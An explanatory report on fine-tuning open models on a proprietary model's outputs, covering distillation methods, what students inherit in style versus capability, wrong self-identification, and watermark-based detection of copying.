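# Fine-tuning open models on a proprietary model's outputs: what the resulting models inherit

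## What is fine-tuning on another model's outputs?

To fine-tune a model on another model's outputs, a developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a second, usually weaker model (the student) to give those answers to the same prompts. The teacher is often proprietary, meaning outsiders can query it but cannot download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or see its training data. The student is usually open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further. The practice is one of a family of methods that researchers call distillation. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes the present-day version as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another.

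A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on an enormous body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which is trained to continue text rather than answer requests. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original GPT-3 usually responded to plain instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop.

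Assistant training turns a base model into a model that answers prompts. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example prompts and answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. People can write the answers, but in the cases this report covers, another model writes them.

### One example, from prompt to update

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the teacher returns "It is Dodoma". Pretend that each word is one token (a real tokenizer would probably split "Dodoma", and a real example would end with a stop marker). The training code joins prompt and answer into one string and runs the student over it. At each position in the answer the student produces a probability for the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer tokens that the teacher had already written. The loss, the number that training tries to make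 small, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $T$ is the number of answer tokens.

Say the student gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "Dodoma" only 0.1, because it puts 0.6 on "Dar", the start of "Dar es Salaam". With natural logarithms the terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is 3.22. (This is also minus the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, the student's probability of writing the whole answer.)

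The software then works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The student computes a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. The upward push on the score of each of the teacher's tokens is one minus the token's current probability: 0.5 for "It", 0.2 for "is" and 0.9 for "Dodoma". The push is therefore largest for the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. If the update raises the three probabilities to 0.55, 0.82 and 0.2, the loss falls to 2.41, and the code moves on to the next of perhaps fifty thousand examples.

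The sum in the loss includes only answer tokens. Wang and colleagues, for instance, set the prompt's weight in the loss to zero. The student model still receives the prompt as input, but it isn't trained to generate prompts.

The formula does not measure whether the teacher's answer is true. If the teacher had written "It is Dar", training would have pushed the student just as hard towards the wrong city. The formula also does not separate the tokens that carry a way of speaking ("It is") from the one that carries a fact. The loss on this example can fall because the student has learned that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, or because it has learned to answer such questions with a short, confident sentence that names a city.

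### Other kinds of distillation

SFT uses one word where the teacher had a whole distribution. At the third position the teacher might have given "Dodoma" 0.90, "Dar" 0.09 and "Arusha" 0.01. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on all of those numbers, which they called soft targets. The loss at one position becomes

$$-\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k$$

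with $q_k$ the teacher's probability for option $k$ and $p_k$ the student's. Their argument was that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot, and the ratio tells the student something about how the teacher generalises. Since such probabilities can be tiny, Hinton and colleagues divide the raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them. A temperature of 2 turns the Tanzanian figures into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

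The effect can be large. On handwritten digits, their small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the soft targets of a bigger network, which made 67. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

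Text is harder, because an answer is a long chain of such choices and there are too many possible chains to list. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compared two approaches to distillation in machine translation. Word-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's soft targets at each position. Sequence-level distillation trains a teacher, has it translate the training sentences, and then trains the student on those translations with the ordinary loss. This keeps only one of the teacher's possible outputs for each sentence, which in their German–English measurements held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The sequence-level students still did better than the word-level ones on English to German and about as well on Thai to English.

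SFT on a chatbot's answers is essentially this recipe with a sampled answer in place of the teacher's (approximately) most probable one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, explains that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective as training on the teacher's probabilities. Training on sampled text is noisier and slower.

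Sequence-level training has a weakness of its own. The student practises on openings that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step leads to a cumulative cost that grows with $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it, token by token. The usual objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, averaged over text that the student produces:

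$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\left[\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

If the student writes "It is Dar", the token "Dar" has probability 0.6 under the student and 0.09 under the teacher, so the penalty is log 0.6 − log 0.09, or about 1.9. The method takes little compute for what it achieves. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model that it had already fine-tuned on another open model's solutions. About 150 training steps raised the student's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 60% to 70%. Song and Zheng point out that, when only the tokens the student wrote are scored, a penalty on "Dar" does not show what should replace it, and the method does little to directly raise the probability of a good token that the student almost never produces. This limitation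 is one reason to do some SFT first.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher has to supply | Works through a text-only interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers (sequence-level) | Teacher | Text | Yes |
| Soft targets | Teacher, or an existing dataset | Probabilities over the vocabulary | No |
| On-policy, reverse KL | Student | Probabilities for the student's own tokens | No |

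What outsiders can do with a proprietary model depends mostly on the last column. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) says that providers place such models behind an interface that hides the next-token probabilities, training data and architecture. Full reverse KL needs a teacher probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens, and the least demanding version needs one number per token, but a text-only interface returns none of these values. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) identifies a second obstacle, which is that these methods assume the teacher and student share a vocabulary.

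Researchers have found partial ways around this. Generative Adversarial Distillation, which *SODA* (2026) aims to replace with a method that uses fewer resources, trains a separate model to tell teacher answers from student answers and rewards the student when its answers are classified as the teacher's. Another approach compares the two sets of answers, derives a written scoring rubric from the differences, and rewards the student for meeting it. Both methods respond to what the current student writes, which is the feature *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses to distinguish such methods from plain SFT. But each reward covers a whole answer, so the student still gets no token-by-token signal. SFT on a closed model's text remains the basic method for copying it.

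### From Self-Instruct to reasoning traces

The modern method took shape within a few months. Self-Instruct, published in December 2022, addressed the supply of prompts. Wang and colleagues started a pool with 175 tasks they wrote by hand. At each step, their program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for new ones. It kept a new instruction only if its wording did not overlap too much with any existing one. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers. This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself. An expert judged only 54% of a sample of 200 valid in every respect, yet GPT-3's score on unseen tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. There was no stronger teacher, so the improvement did not come from a better model's knowledge.

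*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger teacher. In March 2023, the Stanford team had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 examples from the same 175 seeds for under $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them in three hours for under $100. Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted on a website called ShareGPT, so the team didn't need to query ChatGPT. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these conversations for around $300, computing the loss only on the chatbot's turns. Both teams reported near parity with their teachers but described their evaluations as limited.

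By 2025 attention had moved to reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The training loss is the same, but the target text is far longer and includes the working as well as the result. Thinking Machines Lab lists two prominent collections, OpenThoughts-3, with answers from QwQ-32B, and a set of 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. Training on the second brought the older Qwen2.5-7B to 55.5% on AIME'24. Both teachers are open-weight models, because many American developers hide their own models' traces. They do so to prevent others from training on them, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. In 2026 the same approach extends to agents, where the teacher's text records how it worked through a task on the web.

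Developers generate prompts from seeds, scrape them from logs that users have made public, or use material they already have, such as company documents that need labels. The choice depends on the aim. Gudibande and colleagues distinguish local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, from broad imitation, which tries to copy it across everything it does and so needs a very wide range of prompts.

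Developers fine-tune on another model's outputs mainly to save money, as the Alpaca bill shows. Buying answers from a model costs far less than paying people to write them, and the resulting small model is cheap to run. Companies routinely distill their own models; Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. CNAS notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. A rival can use the same technique to shorten its own development, though Toner says that distillation is only one part of a larger training pipeline and cannot reproduce a whole model.

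That last use is the one providers prohibit. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with the company's products, "except for a Permitted Exception", and its consumer terms contain a similar ban. Taori and colleagues cited OpenAI's terms as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. LMSYS also applied those terms to its demo, although the Vicuna data came from a public website. Toner writes that most people regard academic distillation as legitimate if it doesn't lead to a competing product, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have treated covert collection by Chinese firms as a breach of contract.

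### Style, capability and dispositions

A student could take several things from its teacher, and they are easy to confuse. Style is how an answer sounds and looks, including its tone, length, headings and lists. Capability is what the model can get right, such as recalling a fact or finding the bug in a program. Dispositions are what it tends to do when it could do something else, such as declining a request, agreeing with a user who is wrong, or favouring one product over another.

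A single answer can reflect a teacher model's style, capabilities and dispositions. When the teacher declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the polite wording is style, recognising the request as dangerous takes some capability, and declining is a disposition. SFT sums the loss over the same tokens, whichever of these the student learns.

Alpaca resembled its teacher, text-davinci-003, more in style than in accuracy. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to text-davinci-003's short outputs. But it made things up even more than text-davinci-003 did. When they asked it for the capital of Tanzania, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam. They also judged the model not safe enough for general use and put a content filter in front of the public demo. The filter was a separate program, so anyone who repeated the training recipe would get a model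 without it.

Each of these also needs its own test. A reader can see style at a glance. Testing capability requires questions with known answers, preferably ones that the training data did not cover, and testing dispositions requires repeated trials in situations where the model has a choice. Every test needs a comparison with the student's base model, since the student may have had the trait before fine-tuning.

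### Why experiments use stand-in teachers

The cleanest way to learn what a student inherits is to change one thing about the teacher and see what changes in the student. Outsiders cannot retrain a proprietary teacher with and without a given trait, inspect its training data, or read its output probabilities. They can do much of this with an open-weight teacher, and other groups can repeat the work. Many controlled experiments therefore use a model such as Qwen or Llama as the teacher, in place of the proprietary model used in practice.

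It is close to impossible for outsiders to measure how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. According to CNAS, this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts don't have the starting model, the distilled text or the rest of the training data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Experiments with a stand-in teacher can differ from fine-tuning on a proprietary model's outputs in several ways. The gap in ability between teacher and student may be different. Song and Zheng report that a much stronger teacher can produce a worse student, and that the best choice of teacher changes with the student's training budget, so a result from a modest teacher need not hold for a frontier one. Experimenters also often pick both models from one family, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Qwen3. Such models may share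 a vocabulary, much of their training data and sometimes their starting weights, while a closed teacher and an unrelated open student may share none of these. Hidden instructions and filters may also have shaped a commercial teacher's text before anyone saved it. These differences can bias results in opposite directions, since using related models probably makes transfer look easier than it would be from a closed model, while a weak stand-in may have less to pass on.

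## How closely does the student copy the teacher's tone, length and formatting?

A student copies its teacher's style closely, and most of the copying happens early in training. The most direct measurements come from Gudibande and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers. They varied the amount of teacher text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

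Their broad dataset had three sources. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, after the team removed duplicates and non-English text from an initial 90,000. About 27,000 answers came from HC3, a corpus for comparing ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 exchanges came from public Discord channels where users could talk to ChatGPT bots. The prompts were very varied. The average word-overlap score between a prompt and its closest neighbour in the set was 8%, compared with 61% in another instruction collection of similar size. A habit found throughout this data therefore appears across many topics.

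To measure style, the study compared the student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the study also compared two of ChatGPT's own answers to that prompt. Their similarity is a rough ceiling on how similar even a perfect copy would be.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
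| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the student matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt did. The length of its answers was almost unrelated to the length of ChatGPT's before training, but afterward it tracked ChatGPT's nearly as closely as a second ChatGPT answer did. Word choice improved a little less, closing about three quarters of the gap to the similarity between two ChatGPT answers.

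Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens. By then, 99% of answers had an authoritative tone, and the length correlation had risen by about 85% of its eventual gain. The use of lists had made only about half of its gain. Perhaps lists took longer because ChatGPT sounds confident in nearly every answer but uses lists only for some prompts, so the student has to learn when to use them.

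One pair of answers makes the copying concrete. The question was how one reinforcement-learning method, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the best student both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. (Broad tests of knowledge and coding found no improvement in these students either, although crowdworkers rated them highly.)

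### Why style comes first

Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each token in the teacher's answers. It therefore reinforces a formatting habit that appears in thousands of examples far more often than a given fact, which may appear only once.

A toy count shows how much difference this makes. The numbers are invented. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 answers, of which 20,000 open a numbered list and one says that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. Suppose too that the student starts with a probability of 0.1 both for the list marker, at places where the teacher would open a list, and for "Dodoma". Treat all the other tokens as a single alternative, and let each occurrence raise the right token's raw score by

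$$0.01 \times (1 - p)$$

where $p$ is its current probability. The push shrinks as $p$ grows, as in the earlier Tanzanian example, but each step here is much smaller. After its only appearance, "Dodoma" now has a probability of about 0.101. The list marker passes 0.9 after roughly 1,330 appearances, which the student will have seen within about 3,300 answers, or less than 7% of the dataset.

Real training is more complicated, because a fact may turn up in several answers and a larger step would let one example count for more. The 30,000 answers without a list also make the student less likely to open with one, which is how it learns to use lists for some prompts and not others. But the updates for a habit mostly push in the same direction. An example that teaches the student to open a recipe with a numbered list also makes a list more likely in an answer about tax, while training it to answer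 "Dodoma" for the capital of Tanzania does little to help it name the capital of Kazakhstan.

### What changes between the base model and the student

Repetition partly explains why the student copies the teacher's style. Another reason is that pretraining text already contains lists, polite openings and confident summaries, so a base model can write them and fine-tuning mostly has to make it use them. The superficial alignment hypothesis extends this to assistant training in general, holding that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability and assistant training mainly selects a format and style. An earlier paper, LIMA, proposed the hypothesis after 1,000 example answers were enough to train a good assistant.

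That evidence is indirect, since it shows only that a small amount of training is enough. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at what the training changes. They had a fine-tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question plus everything the fine-tuned model had written up to that point, and checked where the fine-tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's options.

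Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "To", along with words that begin apologies and refusals. They clustered near the start of the answer. In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the animal's size were tokens that the base model would have chosen anyway. (The same procedure with two teachers, in place of a student and its base, would locate their divergence tokens.)

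Two of the three model pairs involved chat models from Meta and Mistral. The third compared Llama 2 with a later version of Vicuna, whose first version LMSYS trained on ChatGPT conversations. The share of tokens outside the base model's top three was similarly low for this pair, so the pattern also seems to hold for students of a proprietary teacher.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret, though. The base model always received the fine-tuned model's opening, which can determine much of what follows. Without it, as Lin and colleagues note, base models often repeat the question or add new ones. The few tokens that change can also include the most important one, such as a digit in the answer to a sum.

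Their second experiment avoids some of this difficulty because it involves no fine-tuning. They gave the base models a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers in a typical assistant's style. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on 1,000 test instructions. Three fixed examples can't contain the knowledge needed for 1,000 varied instructions, so the base models must have had most of it already.

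### How much of the change fits in the final layer

If fine-tuning only restyled the text, a developer should be able to reproduce its effect without altering the parts of the network that interpret the text. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried this. A language model's transformer layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a raw score for each possible next token. They froze everything in the base model and trained only an adjustment to the final layer:

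$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Here $f_b(x_t)$ is the frozen layers' output for the text $x_t$, $W_b$ is the original final layer, and $\Delta W_b$ is the adjustment. The training target was the aligned model's probability for every next token, so this was distillation with soft targets. The teachers were open chat models, and each student was the base version of its own teacher. The team trained on about 3,100 questions from four benchmarks and tested on different questions from the same benchmarks.

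Chen and colleagues call what the adjusted layer learns "superficial knowledge". On Llama 2, adjusting the layer removed harmful answers as completely as full chat training had. Results were more mixed on school-level maths problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both truthful and informative.

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: new final layer | Maths: fully aligned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: new final layer | TruthfulQA: fully aligned |
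|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

The new layer recovered at least two thirds of the TruthfulQA gain in every model. In maths it recovered between half and two thirds of the gain on Llama 2, but only about a quarter on Mistral. So a good part of what chat training did for these models was shallow in this sense, though far from all of it.

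Two maths problems show where the layer fell short. In the first, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Base Llama 2 just added the three prices and gave $203. With the new final layer, the model's output stated what it would calculate and gave the correct cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330), but added them incorrectly to get $894. The fully aligned model gave the correct total, $694. In the second problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model with the new layer set out its working neatly but multiplied by three only once, giving 180 metres instead of 540.

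The donut answer also suggests that style and capability are hard to separate cleanly. Setting out the steps is a matter of format, but once the model did so, it multiplied quantities it had previously ignored. On Llama 2 7B, this sort of change nearly quadrupled the maths score. A student can apparently improve at some tasks by copying a layout that lets it use skills it already had. The new layer couldn't supply reliable arithmetic or keep track of every condition in the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute these abilities to deeper processing in the frozen layers.

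The restyling transferred between models. One variant used a linear map that takes the base model's highest raw scores and predicts how alignment would change them. A map trained on the 7B base and aligned models raised the 13B base model's maths accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%.

The exact proportions probably don't carry over to a student of ChatGPT. "Superficial" here means whatever one particular layer could fit, and the conditions were favourable because the teacher's probabilities were available and the teacher and student shared a base model. The timing does agree with Lin and colleagues' findings. With the new layer, the gap between the models nearly disappeared over the first ten or so tokens of an answer but remained larger after that.

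### Recognising a teacher in its student's text

A teacher's style is distinctive enough to identify the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 to the same prompts. It named the correct source for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

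Much of the signal was in the choice of words. A classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy with punctuation removed and the words in random order. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Formatting alone, with all the text blanked out, gave 73.1%. The differences were not only in phrasing, since a classifier still got 91.4% right after another model had paraphrased every answer.

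Sun and colleagues then ran two fine-tuning experiments to separate the teacher's influence from the base model's. In the first, they trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and another on answers from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. In the second, they trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This training reduced the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. A student's recognisable style therefore comes mostly from its teacher and only slightly from its base model.

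A model's style is weak evidence of which model taught it. Sun and colleagues left one model out of a classifier's training, then tested which of the others its answers resembled. The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, and most of Claude's and Gemini's answers as ChatGPT's too. But the classifier has to pick one of the models it was trained on, so a high percentage shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match among those models. The method also can't show which model learned from the other. When they added Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on a large amount of synthetic text, the classifier assigned 55.9% of GPT-4o's answers to Phi-4, even though GPT-4o is the older model.

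Some distinctive habits may also not come from a teacher. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that Qwen often writes multiple-choice exam questions when given no topic, and suggests that this is because of textbooks and exams in the training data.

### Students that give another model's name

A more striking sign of copying is a student that identifies itself as another developer's model. A model gives whatever name its training has made most probable, because it cannot look up its own. If the teacher's answers include lines such as "I am ChatGPT", SFT raises the probability of those words as it does for any others in the answers.

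Many models sometimes give the wrong name for themselves, but most do so rarely. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" About 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. In a survey of 102 models described in another LessWrong post, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude.

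Indirect questions produce far more errors. Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models such questions, with up to three follow-ups, and counted how often each one directly claimed a wrong identity. The rate ranged from 0% to 82% of conversations, and the wrong answers most often pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *STEMMA*, their paper, describes the results as correlational and not concrete evidence of distillation. Some of the questions invite role-play, which may itself lead a model to make up an identity, and another model did all the grading.

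The rate can also change quickly. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer versions more heavily on their own identity, but could not confirm this. If so, the rate depends as much on how carefully a developer removes the mark as on where the data came from.

In an earlier paper, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found wrong identities in 7 of 27 models and attributed them to hallucination instead, because the models' outputs were too different from one another for any to be a copy. That is good evidence against a company simply relabeling ChatGPT. But the training data could still have included some ChatGPT answers, which could teach a model the wrong name without making its other outputs match. When the Chinese company iFlytek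 faced this accusation over its Spark model, it said the similarity came from widely used datasets that happened to contain OpenAI links.

In other cases, distillation seems an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini Pro claimed, in Chinese, to be Baidu's chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also in Chinese, has called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Chinese web pages full of chatbot conversations could explain both cases, even if neither company deliberately trained on a rival's answers.

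### Watermark traces

Providers can also deliberately watermark their models' outputs. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a pattern that a reader won't notice but software can detect. Before the model picks each token, the watermarking software combines the preceding tokens with a secret key and uses the result to label part of the vocabulary "green". It then raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can later detect the watermark by counting the green tokens. In one example, the watermarked text had 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have produced about 9.

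Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked whether a student picks up some of this pattern. The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, an open-weight stand-in for a proprietary model, and the student was the older Llama 7B. They had the teacher write 100,000 instructions with answers, then mixed watermarked and unwatermarked examples in different proportions.

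Simply checking the student's own writing for the watermark doesn't work well. The green list changes with every pair of preceding tokens, so the student can only have learned to favour green tokens after pairs that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore fed the student watermarked text from the teacher and checked, position by position, whether its predicted next token was green. They counted each combination of tokens only once, so that repetition couldn't inflate the result. Since a quarter of the vocabulary is green at any point, a student that never saw watermarked text should score

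$$S \sim \text{Binomial}(N,\ 0.25)$$

over $N$ scored tokens. With a million tokens, one would expect about 250,000 green ones, and a total of 251,850 or more would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tries. An excess of less than one fifth of a percentage point is thus enough for a very confident result. When only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked, their test reached that level of confidence.

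This is much stronger statistical evidence than a classifier's guess or a mistaken name, but it works only if the provider watermarked its text and the tester has the key. A student can also lose the trace. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to produce watermarked text stopped doing so after further fine-tuning on ordinary text.

### Why a trace does not prove deliberate distillation

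Even a clear watermark shows only that the student's training data contained the teacher's text, not how the text got there. The developer may have sent the teacher a million prompts or downloaded a dataset that someone else published. Sander and colleagues also raise the possibility that the developer hired crowdworkers who quietly used ChatGPT.

The most ordinary way for a model to pick up a chatbot's style is through web text. By early 2023, people had posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that Gudibande and colleagues could assemble their entire broad dataset without using OpenAI's interface. Any company that has since collected web pages for pretraining has probably also collected a lot of chatbot text, including phrases like "As ChatGPT" and a list-heavy style. A model trained on those pages could pick up these traits without anyone having decided to copy a chatbot.

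Distillation can also go undetected, because a developer can delete every line that names the teacher, teach the student its own name, and finish with training on other text. So the absence of a mark isn't strong evidence that a developer didn't distill a rival's model, especially when the missing mark is self-identification, which is the easiest to remove.

A provider that has kept the answers it sent to a suspected account can get closer to proof by running the watermark test on them. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, again with 5% of the training data coming from the teacher, the probability of a chance result was around one in a million when 0.1% of the saved answers had ended up in the student's training set. When 10% had, the probability was below $10^{-30}$. This result links the student to a particular set of answers, but the provider still needs account records to link those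 answers to the developer.

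## Does imitating chat answers add knowledge or skill?

Training a small model on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers changed its style far more than its knowledge or skill. Gudibande and colleagues evaluated models trained this way on three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects), Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia), and HumanEval (short programming tasks graded by a set of checks). Scores stayed flat or fell as the team added more ChatGPT text, and the trained models did not improve on their base models in any of the tests.

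A better base model helped much more. Scores rose steadily from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA 7B and then LLaMA 13B. The study uses size as a proxy for the quality of the base model, but GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ in their pretraining data, so this isn't a clean test of size. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that an imitation dataset perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data couldn't make up the difference.

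### Broad and local imitation on Natural Questions

The same team also built a dataset for just one of the tests, Natural Questions. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar questions with answers of a few words. They then trained separate students on the resulting 6,000 examples.

| Student | Before imitation | After broad data | After targeted data | ChatGPT |
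|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The 13B model started 11 points behind ChatGPT and gained 7 from the targeted data, so it closed about 64% of the gap:

$$\frac{27-20}{31-20} \approx 0.64$$

The 7B model closed 5 points of its 14-point gap, or about 36%. The broad data widened the gap for both models, from 14 points to 21 for the 7B model and from 11 to 16 for the larger one.

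Local imitation is therefore much more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole. It's less clear whether the student models learned new facts or learned to give facts they already had in the form that the test rewards. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, and the targeted examples all had short answers of the right kind. Unless the 6,000 generated questions happened to cover many of the facts tested, much of the gain probably came from learning the form of the answers. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way of training a model to extract its own knowledge.

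Format could also explain part of the drop after broad imitation. A student that has learned to reply to "who won the 1988 World Series?" with a confident paragraph can name the right team and still fail an exact-match test. The study attributes the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks, but doesn't separate answers in the wrong form from facts that the model had lost. (It describes the Natural Questions test as zero-shot in one place and three-shot in another. This matters because worked examples in the prompt would have shown the student which form to use.)

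Some of the loss may be real forgetting. The reported learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.002. That is 200 times the rate used by Zhou and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Raghavendra and colleagues, all discussed below. If the reported figure is right, updates that large could easily have damaged what LLaMA had learned in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues leave open whether mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, or penalising large changes to the weights, would have prevented the drop.

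The paper acknowledges three other possible confounders. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although a teacher can help in other ways, such as judging the student's answers during reinforcement learning. The data was also collected by simple methods, and a more selective choice of prompts might have taught more per example. If ChatGPT's score was inflated, the true gap was smaller and targeted data closed more than 64% of it, but this wouldn't explain why the 13B model fell from 20 to 15.

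### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its ability in pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) argues that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to train an assistant.

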